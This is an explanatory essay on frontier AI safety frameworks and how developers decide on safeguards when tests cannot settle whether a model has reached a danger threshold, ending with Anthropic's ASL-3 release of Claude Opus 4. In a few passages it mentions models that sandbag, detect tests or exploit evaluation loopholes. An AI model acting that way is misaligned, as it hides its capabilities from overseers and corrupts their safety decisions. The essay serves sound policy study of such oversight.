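# When an AI lab cannot tell whether a model has reached a danger threshold: precautionary safeguards and their alternatives

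## Capability thresholds and what it means to be unsure about one

In a frontier safety framework, an AI developer states which abilities would make a future model dangerous, how it will test for them, and what safeguards it will apply to a model that has them. "Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

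The frameworks are easiest to apply when a model clearly has or clearly lacks the dangerous ability. In 2025 and 2026, several developers ran tests on their own models that supported neither conclusion, and they had to decide whether to apply the stronger safeguards anyway.

### How a framework works

A person with the right training can make some biological weapons on a fairly modest budget. Few people have that training, and fewer still would want to use it this way. If a model could coach a novice as well as a human expert can, many more people would be able to make these weapons.

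Holden Karnofsky built his account of if-then commitments around this case in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and that it will delay release or further development until they are. Karnofsky had worked on the idea with METR in 2023, and he credits the name to an earlier paper.

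A capability threshold is the stated level of a dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. In his example, a malicious person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep expertise. A model reaches the threshold if its advice gives that person a substantial chance (he suggests more than 10 percent) of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

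The developer may offer the model only in ways that would reliably keep a determined user from getting such advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to get them. Both are hard. Users keep finding "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that get a model to break its rules, and anyone who holds the weights can undo the model's training to refuse such requests. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even store it. The higher standard for a threshold is the set of safeguards that a framework attaches to it.

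Part of the appeal is that people who disagree about AI can accept the same promise. Someone who expects the capability within a year expects the safeguards by then, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects to pay for little beyond the tests. But the promise only works if someone can determine whether a given model has the capability.

### Capability as a stand-in for risk

People ultimately care about harm, and other industries set their limits in those terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable.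 An AI developer could in principle adopt the same type of limit, such as a maximum increase in the probability that terrorists acquire a biological weapon.

Nobody can yet estimate that probability reliably. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then map the paths from a model's abilities to harm and work out the capability at which risk would exceed the limit. They recommend that the company base its decisions mainly on that capability, because capability is easier to measure than risk.

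Uncertainty about a threshold can take two forms. The threshold may be set at the wrong point, since the danger from a capability also depends on things outside the model. For instance, if suppliers of synthetic DNA screened their customers well enough, expert advice might not be enough to make a weapon. Even if the threshold is in the right place, a developer may be unable to tell whether a model has reached it. Most of the disputed decisions of 2025 and 2026 concern this second problem.

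### The three main frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on laboratory biosafety levels, with ASL-2 as the ordinary standard and ASL-3 as the stricter one. Its lower weapons threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The ASL-3 safeguards include tighter security for the model's weights and classifiers, which are separate programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026)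 keeps a very similar threshold for chemical and biological weapons and a promise to maintain the ASL-3 protections. For the industry, it recommends a "strong argument" that risk is low instead of fixed levels, but Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations on its own. Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some readers.

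An early version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, marked "Beta", had four levels of risk, from low to critical. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and has two levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI explained the change in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A "High" capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a model that has one. A "Critical" capability creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and safeguards must then cover development too. In biology, "High" means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. "Critical" means enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole engineering cycle through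 connected equipment without human involvement. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that a further revision was under way. By November, OpenAI had added "safety cases", evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

Google DeepMind calls the thresholds in its Frontier Safety Framework Critical Capability Levels. To set one, the company identifies the main paths by which a model could lead to severe harm and the minimal set of capabilities the model would need. Version 3.0, excerpted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, has levels for misuse, machine learning research, and misalignment (roughly, a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). The first level for weapons of mass destruction covers models whose help to actors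 with low to medium resources results in additional expected harm "at severe scale". That wording is closer to a risk threshold than Anthropic's or OpenAI's because it refers to the harm as well as the help. It is also harder to test directly, for the reason Koessler and colleagues give.

All three began as voluntary documents. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write something similar, but no regulator enforced the promise. Some jurisdictions now have legal requirements. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers how they define and assess thresholds. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices fit the Californian and European requirements, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Outside scrutiny remains limited, though. The Centre for the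 Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, noted in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that even the new public reports under Anthropic's revised policy rely largely on self-reporting. So a company that is unsure whether its model has reached a threshold mostly decides for itself what it must do.

### Why tests leave doubt

Nobody can run the experiment that would come closest to settling whether a model has reached a danger threshold for biological weapons. It would give determined novices basic laboratory equipment and access to the model, ask them to produce and release a biological weapon, and compare them with a group that had only textbooks and a search engine. In his Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky starts from this trial and works toward tests that are practical.

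One step down, participants attempt laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest parts of the work, using a harmless substitute for the pathogen. These studies are expensive and slow. Alternatively, a human expert can stand in for a future model and advise novices over chat. This shows where novices get stuck and what good advice looks like, which helps researchers design quicker tests, but it gives no direct evidence about any particular model. Written questions about biology and chemistry are at the bottom. These simple tests were the most common kind in 2024.

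Simple tests are useful because failing one can show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. For example, answering questions about a pathogen is much easier than coaching a novice through making it. If every model that can do the coaching can also answer the questions, then a model that fails to answer them can't do the coaching. Passing proves very little, since many models could answer the questions without being able to coach a novice.

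Easy tests worked well while models were weak. When a model failed them, developers could reasonably conclude that the threshold was some way off. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, warned that as models improved, easy tests would provide neither reassurance nor a clear sign of danger. Testers call such tests saturated. By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) was describing this situation in biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not make a strong case that the risk was high either. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity".

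The one-way inference assumes that a model which fails the test did its best. This may be wrong if elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do, is weak. Testers can try different prompts, give the model tools or train it further on the task, and without enough of this work a model may fail at something it can do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, reports that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Tests can also overstate a model's ability if it scores well because it has memorised similar questions.

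Harder tests would only partly solve this. Anthropic supported an extensive wet-lab trial, a study of people doing physical laboratory work, but still found the results ambiguous. Such a trial also takes so long that more powerful models are available by the time it finishes, so a clear negative result for one model would not settle whether its successor has reached the threshold.

Karnofsky proposed the "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could in principle run within about a year. For biological weapons, it might test whether the model can guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. Failure would be strong evidence that the model is below the threshold. A pass would still leave some doubt, since success in a controlled setting does not establish that a model raises the danger in the world. But no better test would remain, so Karnofsky argues that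 the developer should arguably assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability, and act on it. This seems right, but it gives no guidance for the more common situation, in which a model has passed the quick tests and has not yet taken the hard one.

### Shown, not shown and ruled out

A team that tests a model against the biological threshold can arrive at three different findings:

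- The capability was **shown**. For example, novices with the model did far better than novices without it on a demanding substitute for the real task.
- The capability was **ruled out**. After serious elicitation, the model failed at things that any model above the threshold would manage.
- The capability was **not shown**, and not ruled out either. The evidence supports neither of the other findings.

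Ordinary language makes the last two easy to confuse. A lab can truthfully say "We found no evidence that the model can help a novice build a weapon" about a model that failed every test under expert prompting, a model that nobody has tested, or a model that passed every quick test while the laboratory study is still running. The lab has ruled something out only in the first case.

In practice, a developer has "ruled out" a dangerous capability when it can make a strong argument that the model lacks it, and how strong is a matter of judgement. Karnofsky thinks it will probably never be possible to exclude such a capability completely, partly because later improvements can add abilities to an existing model. A company that demands near-proof will be unsure about almost all of its capable models, while one that accepts a weak argument will rarely be unsure, so its framework's requirements for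 doubtful cases will seldom apply.

A finding can also change while the model stays roughly the same. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "Critical" cybersecurity capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. By 1 September it had gathered more evidence and run more evaluations, and it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold.

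### Three rules for the doubtful case

Suppose a developer has a finished model that passes the quick biology tests, but the study with novices will take months. The developer could follow one of three rules.

Under the **rule-in rule**, the higher standard applies only once evidence shows that the model has reached the threshold. The developer releases the model with ordinary safeguards, because nobody has shown that it can coach a novice. Amazon's framework, as excerpted by METR, leans toward this rule because it applies safeguards when evaluations "demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold.

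Under the **rule-out rule**, the higher standard applies until evidence shows that the model is below the threshold. The same developer, with the same results, must put the stronger safeguards in place before release and may remove them if the study later comes out clearly negative. Precautionary application means applying the higher standard without having determined that the model reached the threshold.

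In **release-first testing**, the developer releases the model under the lower standard and completes the dangerous-capability tests afterwards. This differs from the rule-in rule in that the evidence may be missing at release only because the developer has not yet looked for it.

The rule-in and rule-out rules agree about what to do once a capability has been shown or ruled out, but they disagree about who carries the burden of proof until then. The choice between them matters more when the quick tests saturate, meaning that a model starts passing all of them. Those results change nothing under the rule-in rule, but under the rule-out rule they remove the developer's grounds for staying at the lower standard.

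A developer can reduce the problem by leaving a safety buffer, which means setting its test threshold below the dangerous capability so that safeguards apply as a model approaches it. This allows more time, but the developer still needs a rule for unclear results, because a result can be just as unclear at the earlier threshold as at the later one.

Bengio and colleagues report that multiple companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because pre-release testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic says it has done the same. The company had hoped to use the moment a model crossed a threshold to persuade governments and other companies to act. Uncertainty about whether its models had crossed one was enough reason for Anthropic to protect them, but a weak argument for asking others to act.

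## Should doubt trigger the higher standard? The argument and the objections

A developer that cannot tell whether its model has reached a danger threshold might release a dangerous model with ordinary safeguards, or put strong safeguards on a model that doesn't need them. Advocates of precaution argue that the first mistake is so much worse that the developer should be willing to make the second fairly often.

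### The precautionary argument

The case for the rule-out rule has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The two mistakes have very different costs. Under-protecting a dangerous model could contribute to a catastrophe that nobody can undo. Over-protecting a harmless one costs money and inconveniences users until the developer removes the safeguards.
2. The developer creates the risk and holds most of the evidence about it. It should therefore have to show that the model is below the threshold, and outsiders should not have to show that it is above.
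3. If safeguards apply only once tests have shown the capability, a developer can avoid them by testing badly.
4. So the higher standard should apply until the developer can make a strong argument that the model is below the threshold.

Different writers have defended different parts of this argument. An April 2023 forum post, *Shifting the burden of proof*, argued that companies should have to develop tests that can prove their models safe, and that everyone should err on the side of caution until they can. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, written in 2024 for the American standards agency NIST, gives developers the same advice, on the grounds that capability testing is a very young science and nobody has studied whether the safeguards prevent catastrophes.

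The second premise comes from other industries. According to *Affirmative safety* (2024), developers or manufacturers in high-risk industries with mature risk management must show that risk stays below an acceptable level. The premise seems especially strong for AI because outsiders see so little. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compared companies' published reports on chemical and biological tests with a reporting standard, and called for more transparency where reports remain limited. Zach Stein-Perlman complained in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* that companies usually don't explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate safety.

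The third premise is that the rule-out rule gives developers a better incentive to test well than the rule-in rule does. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks that the model does poorly on. Under the rule-in rule, extra testing can only add to a developer's obligations, whereas a developer that puts little effort into testing under the rule-out rule has to keep the safeguards. But the rule-out rule only creates this incentive if someone checks the quality of the tests, because a badly run test can also wrongly indicate that the model is below the threshold.

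The second and third premises are about who should have to produce evidence. Only the first bears directly on whether to apply safeguards to a particular model, and it justifies them only above some level of doubt, which depends on the numbers.

### A worked example

All the figures here are invented. Suppose a model above the threshold, released under the lower standard, has a 1-in-1,000 chance each quarter of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million a quarter. The higher standard reduces this by 80 percent and costs $8 million a quarter. A model below the threshold causes no such harm, so applying the higher standard to it has no benefit.

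If the developer knew that the model was above the threshold, it would be spending $8 million to prevent $80 million of expected harm. If it thinks there is only a probability p that the model is above, the safeguards prevent p × $80 million. They are worth their cost when

p × $80 million > $8 million,

which is to say whenever p is greater than 10 percent. A developer that is 85 percent sure its model is harmless should still apply the higher standard.

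The result depends heavily on the 1-in-1,000 figure, which nobody can estimate well. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100, the break-even probability falls to 1 percent. If it is 1 in 10,000, the safeguards prevent only $8 million of harm even on a model that is certainly dangerous, which is less than they cost. So people who disagree about precaution may disagree about how likely a dangerous model is to cause a catastrophe, and better capability tests would not settle that.

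The example adds up the harm to everyone, but the developer pays for the safeguards and other people suffer most of the damage. A company that expected to bear less than a tenth of the harm would not find the safeguards worth paying for, even if it knew the model was dangerous. The Federation of American Scientists makes the broader point that private companies may not fully account for risks to society, and it concludes that voluntary frameworks cannot replace public policy.

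### Safeguards that do not exist yet

So far the safeguards were ready to switch on. Suppose instead that the developer must spend $20 million to build them, and that a better test will settle the question in one month. (Assume that it can build them fast enough to cover the month.)

The decision now affects only one month of protection. If the model is above the threshold, the safeguards prevent about $26.7 million of expected harm in that month. They cost $20 million to build and $2.7 million to run, so the break-even probability is $22.7 million divided by $26.7 million, or 85 percent. By this calculation, a developer that thinks its model is more likely than not to be dangerous could still do better by releasing it without the safeguards and waiting for the test.

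That estimate is too pessimistic for most developers, because it charges the whole $20 million to a single month. If the test shows that the model is above the threshold, the developer will need the safeguards anyway, so building them early wastes the money only if the model is below it. This lowers the break-even to about 49 percent. The developer may also reuse the safeguards for later models. If four models in a row each need a month of protection, each model's share of the building cost is $5 million, and the break-even is about 29 percent.

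| Situation | Harm prevented if the model is above the threshold | Cost of the safeguards | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready, used for a quarter | $80 million | $8 million | 10% |
| Ready, used for a month | $26.7 million | $2.7 million | 10% |
| Built for one month's use | $26.7 million | $22.7 million | 85% |
| Built early, but needed later if the model is above | $26.7 million | $2.7 million, plus $20 million if the model is below | 49% |
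| Built once and shared by four models | $26.7 million each | $7.7 million each | 29% |

If a model has a 30 percent chance of being above the threshold, a developer that prepared safeguards in advance should protect it, but a developer that must build them for this model alone should not, even though the evidence about the model is the same. This result is awkward because it gives the unprepared developer an excuse for leaving the model unprotected.

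If-then commitments deal with the excuse by requiring delay when the safeguards are missing. In the example, holding the model back for a month prevents all of that month's expected harm, which is about $33 million if the model is above the threshold. A large developer could easily lose more than that from the delay, so it would much rather have the safeguards ready. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one of the original goals was for commitments to be "forcing functions" that made companies work urgently on safeguards before they needed them. He thinks a commitment can do this without being ironclad, as long as it would be embarrassing to fall short of it.

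### Stolen and published weights

The one-month calculation assumes that the developer's exposure ends with the test, because after a bad result the developer adds safeguards or withdraws the model. That works for a model running on the developer's own servers, but not once other people have the weights. Goemans and colleagues point out that nobody can effectively take an open model offline, because people can copy it and pass it on.

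Suppose the developer publishes the weights at the start of the month, and people use the model for three years. If the model is above the threshold, the expected harm is $100 million a quarter, or $1.2 billion in total, and anyone with the weights can remove any protections they came with. Suppose also that waiting a month for a decisive test would cost $22.7 million, the same sum that gave a break-even of 85 percent before. Waiting is now worth the cost if the chance that the model is above the threshold is more than about 2 percent.

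The same applies to theft, weighted by its probability. A classifier added in the second month has no effect on a copy stolen in the first. The developer therefore needs the higher standard's security measures earlier than its filters on users' requests, and can't rely on adding security after a bad test result. Security is also expensive. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that developers are not on track to protect their weights against states and will probably abandon their current plans.

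However, open models can have enormous benefits, and Karnofsky suggests in his Carnegie Endowment primer that some risks might justify tighter restrictions on closed models without justifying the loss of open ones. On this view, a month's wait in the example, or a decision never to publish, may cost the world much more than $22.7 million.

### Why a clear test result is not a ruling-out

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its model is above the threshold. It runs a test that misses 20 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 30 percent of safe ones. The test doesn't flag the model. Has the developer ruled the capability out?

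Imagine 100 models like this one. Thirty are above the threshold, and the test misses 6 of them. Seventy are below, and the test correctly clears 49. So 55 models get a clear result, and 6 of those 55 are dangerous. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(above, given a clear result) = (0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.06 / 0.55 ≈ 0.11

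The test cut the probability from 30 percent to 11 percent, which is still slightly above the 10 percent break-even, so a developer with safeguards ready should keep them on. A flag would also have been inconclusive, because the test flags 45 of the 100 models and only 24 of those, a little more than half, are dangerous.

If a second test with the same error rates also came back clear, the probability would fall to about 3 percent, provided the two tests' errors were independent. Often they won't be. If both tests understate the model's abilities because the testers used the same poor prompts, the second result adds very little. To get below 1 percent with a single test and the same rate of false flags, the developer would need a test that missed fewer than about 1 in 60 dangerous models.

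If weak elicitation raises the miss rate in this calculation from 20 percent to 70 percent, the test clears dangerous models as often as safe ones. Passing the test then leaves the probability that a model is dangerous unchanged at 30 percent. Under the rule-in rule, the developer could still release the model, since nothing has shown the capability. Under the rule-out rule, the test would give the developer no grounds for releasing it, as long as whoever reviews the result knows how weak the elicitation was.

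### Inability arguments

Nuclear power, aviation and other safety-critical industries already use safety cases to argue that a system is safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that each safety case covers a system used in a particular setting. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe unless the developer makes a convincing argument that it isn't. The rule-out rule places the same burden of proof on the developer.

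In the simplest safety case for an AI model, the developer argues that the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards. This inability argument is the formal version of ruling a capability out. A developer that can't make it may turn to a control argument, which is that the model could not cause the harm with its safeguards in place. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) still distinguishes between a system that can't cause serious harm however anyone modifies it and a capable system that its developer has restricted. Under the rule-out rule, a developer without a good inability argument needs a control argument, which would be about the higher standard.

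*Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer and colleagues, breaks the inability argument into five claims that the developer must support:

1. The tests use proxy tasks, safe stand-ins for the harmful activity, and a model that can't do these tasks can't do the harmful thing either.
2. The model fails the proxy tasks even after the developer has trained it on them.
3. That extra training would have brought the ability out if the model had it.
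4. The model will remain incapable for as long as people are using it, even as it learns or as others modify it.
5. The testers are about as good as real users, and the model itself, at finding ways to cause harm.

It is much easier to prove the opposite, since the developer only has to get the model to perform the proxy tasks.

#### Choosing the tests

Goemans and colleagues work through an example in cybersecurity. The feared outcome is that a model lets a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The proxy tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a test system to find a hidden string. One set covers finding weaknesses and another covers exploiting them. The developer needs evidence that these exercises predict success in real attacks. To judge which score would be worrying,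 it also needs to know how well non-experts and apprentices score without the model. Ideally it would measure this by experiment, although participants may not have the motivation or the constraints of real attackers.

In *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), Luca Righetti argued more simply that a test supports a claim of inability if the test is clearly easier than the real task and the model clearly fails it. He applied this to o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024, before finishing a hands-on laboratory study. OpenAI concluded that the model couldn't give a novice meaningful help with laboratory work, and cited three multiple-choice tests.

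The final model scored 81 percent on ProtocolQA, which tests finding errors in laboratory protocols. Human experts with internet access had scored about 79 percent. A near-final version scored 69 percent on a test of obscure practical knowledge, for which OpenAI gave no expert score. The model scored below experts on a test of DNA cloning problems, with about 39 percent against their 60 percent, though guessing would have scored 20 percent. But those problems are harder than some of the work a weapon would require, so a model could fail them and still be useful to a novice. Righetti couldn't tell whether o1-preview met OpenAI's definition of high risk, and he wasn't sure that OpenAI could either.

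Even the easy test, ProtocolQA, may be a poor proxy for whether a model can help in the laboratory. Righetti thought that clearly failing it would be solid evidence that a model can't. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* is more doubtful, because the test's designers put artificial errors into public protocols, and a real attacker could look up the correct version.

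#### Getting the model's best performance

Goemans and colleagues want elicitation to continue for several rounds, until the gains from better prompts, tools and training start to run out. They also want someone independent to review the records of the test runs afterwards. According to *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, developers mostly don't test versions specially trained to show how far a model can go on a dangerous task, which is an important part of elicitation.

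Even thorough testing can underestimate a model's abilities. The training examples may be poor, or a state may have better ones. A model could also "sandbag", or deliberately perform worse than it can. Goemans and colleagues considered this very unlikely for 2024 models, but Redwood Research now counts both sandbagging and models' awareness of being tested as plausible weaknesses of tests for covert abilities.

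#### Allowing for later improvement

A model's abilities can grow after release as people learn to use it. In Righetti's example, a Google team combined GPT-4 Turbo with debugging tools several months after its release and raised its score on a cyberattack benchmark from 5–25 percent to 75–100 percent, depending on the task. An inability argument therefore needs a margin. *Safety Cases* suggests testing easier versions of the dangerous task to see how far the model is from being able to do the real one. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the margin covers a year of expected improvement from better prompting and tools, plus a certain amount of further training. Once the improvements exceed the margin, the safety case expires and the developer must write a new one.

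If the five claims are independent and a developer is 95 percent confident in each, it should be only 77 percent confident that all five hold. If one fails, the model may still be safe, but the argument no longer shows that it is. Goemans and colleagues recommend research on assigning probabilities to claims in this way.

Inability arguments also weaken as models become more capable. *Safety Cases* rates tests of dangerous capabilities as potentially very strong evidence but rates their scalability "weak", because a model able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities too. The developer could then no longer argue that the model lacks them, and would have to base its case on safeguards.

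### How much proof is enough?

A literal demand for proof of safety would prevent every release, because nobody can completely rule out a hidden capability. A commenter on the 2023 forum post *Reframing the burden of proof* proposed a "burden of evidence" instead. The commenter expected that, in practice, a developer would report that it had put a certain amount of effort into attacking its own model and found no problems.

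That is more realistic, but it leaves open how much effort is enough. The break-even sum suggests that a developer has ruled out a capability, for practical purposes, when the remaining probability is too low to justify the cost of the safeguards. In the example with safeguards ready, a remaining probability of 11 percent is slightly too high, but 3 percent is low enough.

A stricter standard gives a very different answer. Buhl and colleagues sketch one, only as an illustration, in which a risk is unacceptable if the chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is 1 in 10 million a year or more. In the worked example, a model above the threshold has roughly a 1-in-250 chance of causing a disaster each year. If that disaster would kill at least 1,000 people, the developer would need to show that the probability of the model being above the threshold is less than about 1 in 40,000,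 and no existing test comes close to showing that.

Goemans and colleagues avoid numerical standards because they think numbers would look more rigorous than anyone can yet make them. This is a fair worry, but a developer that releases a model has already decided that the remaining doubt is small enough. It seems better for the developer to state a rough figure and the reasons for it than to leave both unstated.

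### Refusing legitimate users

Safeguards against dangerous uses of biology can also block students, vaccine researchers and doctors. According to Karnofsky's primer, it is an open problem to train models to refuse harmful requests reliably without making them refuse nearly everything. Removing the relevant material from the training data has a similar drawback, because it might make the model worse at chemistry and biology in general.

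These costs should be counted. If over-refusal costs legitimate users $24 million a quarter, the total cost of the higher standard in the example rises from $8 million to $32 million, and the break-even point rises from 10 percent to 40 percent. This is a strong objection to crude safeguards but a weaker one to the higher standard as a whole, because protecting the weights from theft doesn't block users' questions. A developer can also narrow what its classifiers block, or give verified researchers wider access.

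It is harder to say who should make this trade-off. Koessler and colleagues write that anyone setting an acceptable level of risk must decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty about all of these. They consider regulators the most legitimate decision-makers.

### False alarms

A developer that applies the higher standard to models with a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, the break-even point, will do so unnecessarily nine times out of ten. The break-even calculation already allows for this, but it leaves out the effect on public attention. If companies keep announcing precautions and nothing happens, people may stop listening by the time a model is dangerous.

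There is some evidence for this worry. Anthropic found that doubt was enough to justify its own safeguards but made a weak case for action by the rest of the industry. Tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, have met hostility from some critics. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken* quotes David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, claiming that AI evaluations are based on "a flawed methodology, effectively designed to grab headlines". Scheming tests don't measure a capability threshold, but a weak claim about a threshold could easily get the same response.

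The best remedy is probably for developers to distinguish announcements of precautions from announcements that a model has a dangerous capability. "We have not ruled this out, so we are protecting the model" is a claim about the state of the tests, while "The model can do this" is much stronger and needs stronger evidence. Righetti observes in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* that passing the current tests leaves it unclear whether a model is dangerous. A developer can use easy tests to decide on its own safeguards, but it needs harder ones to persuade a government.

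### Moving the threshold

If crossing a threshold triggers burdensome requirements, a developer has a reason not to admit that its model has crossed it. GovAI reports that Anthropic gave this as a justification for rewriting its policy in 2026, because higher thresholds in the old version would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. A rule-out rule makes the trigger more sensitive, so it could strengthen this incentive. A developer that can't argue that its model is below a threshold may decide that the threshold was set in the wrong place.

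Vague wording makes this easier. The Federation of American Scientists noted in 2024 that Anthropic's first policy depended on whether a model would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophic misuse, and reasonable people can disagree about what is substantial. Using risk itself as the trigger would not help much either, because developers would then have an incentive to produce low risk estimates, as Koessler and colleagues warn.

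The rule-in rule doesn't remove the temptation, though. It also lets the developer avoid safeguards by testing badly, which outsiders can hardly detect. A change to a published threshold is at least visible, and critics can ask why it came just as a model was approaching it. It would help to set the threshold before the test results arrive and to have someone outside the company review any change. Cheaper safeguards would help too, since a developer has little reason to avoid a trigger that costs it only $8 million a quarter.

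### Losing ground to rivals

In another reply to the 2023 forum post, a commenter worried that overly strict rules might stop a responsible developer from being the first to deploy very powerful AI, and let a less responsible one do so instead. Karnofsky's primer proposes an escape clause for this situation, which would let a developer stop keeping its commitments if someone who doesn't keep them is close to building more capable models. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite went further. According to the critical *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous, arguing that blindly following such a principle in a competitive market would not make the world safer.

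Safeguards prevent less harm if a comparable model is available elsewhere without them, because some of the people the developer blocks will switch to it. Suppose this halves the harm prevented, from $80 million to $40 million a quarter. The break-even probability then doubles, from 10 percent to 20 percent. The precautionary argument is therefore strongest for a developer whose model is clearly ahead, because malicious users can't switch to an equally capable one.

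But a developer can usually apply the higher standard as a precaution without stopping. If its safeguards are ready, it can release the model on schedule, and its only disadvantages against rivals are the cost of running the safeguards and some frustrated customers. The objection is much stronger when the safeguards don't exist and delay is the only way to comply. The security part of the higher standard may even help a developer in a race, because a rival that steals the weights gets the model without having to build it.

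## Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards, May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under the ASL-3 standard, a stronger set of safeguards that it had never used before. It had not determined that the model had reached the weapons threshold. On the same day it released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the ordinary ASL-2 standard.

Anthropic had largely made this decision before it had the test results. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the danger threshold to need only ASL-2 safeguards, but it had improved on some weapons-related tasks. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to protect its next, most advanced model whether or not it had established that the protections were necessary. It wanted them in place before they became compulsory, and it expected the first attempt to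 need fixing. In the terms of the worked example, Anthropic had already built the safeguards, so a fairly small probability of danger was enough to justify switching them on.

### From a sixfold margin to "sufficiently far below"

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, dealt with uncertainty by testing early. The company would test its models every three months with a safety buffer of 6x, so the tests were meant to give a warning while a model still needed about a sixfold increase in scale to reach the dangerous capability. Anthropic counted both extra computing power and better algorithms as scaling.

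In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found several lapses. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. More seriously, it admitted that it could not predict a buffer with confidence using its existing methods, so it had relied on observation and "rough predictions". It had finished its latest round of tests three days late, and some tests omitted basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

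Anthropic thought that all of this posed minimal risk. It lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that a rushed schedule led to worse elicitation. That may be true, but a model can improve more in the longer interval, so other things being equal, the change called for a larger margin. Anthropic had also just found that it couldn't measure its existing margin.

The policy that came out of this review relied on a written argument instead of a number. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* quoted the central provision, which keeps a model under ASL-2 if Anthropic concludes, after testing, that it is "sufficiently below the relevant Capability Thresholds". To support that conclusion, staff must write a report that makes "an affirmative case for why the Capability Threshold is sufficiently far away", and send it to the chief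 executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. When Anthropic announced the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, it said the higher standard is compulsory if models reach the thresholds, "or if we have not yet determined that they are sufficiently far below them".

This rule lets Anthropic keep the weaker safeguards only if it can rule out that the model has reached the threshold. The word "far" still implies a buffer, but Anthropic now decides case by case how large that buffer must be.

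### What the tests of Opus 4 found

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the two models, describes how staff tested several versions of each model from different points in training, including "helpful-only" versions not trained to refuse harmful requests. They reported every version's scores because some versions were better at biology and others at programming. A second internal team criticised the findings, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision.

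The threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Anthropic's own tests covered only biology. It relied on analysis by British and American government institutes for chemical weapons. An American nuclear agency tested for nuclear and radiological risks, and Anthropic does not publish those results.

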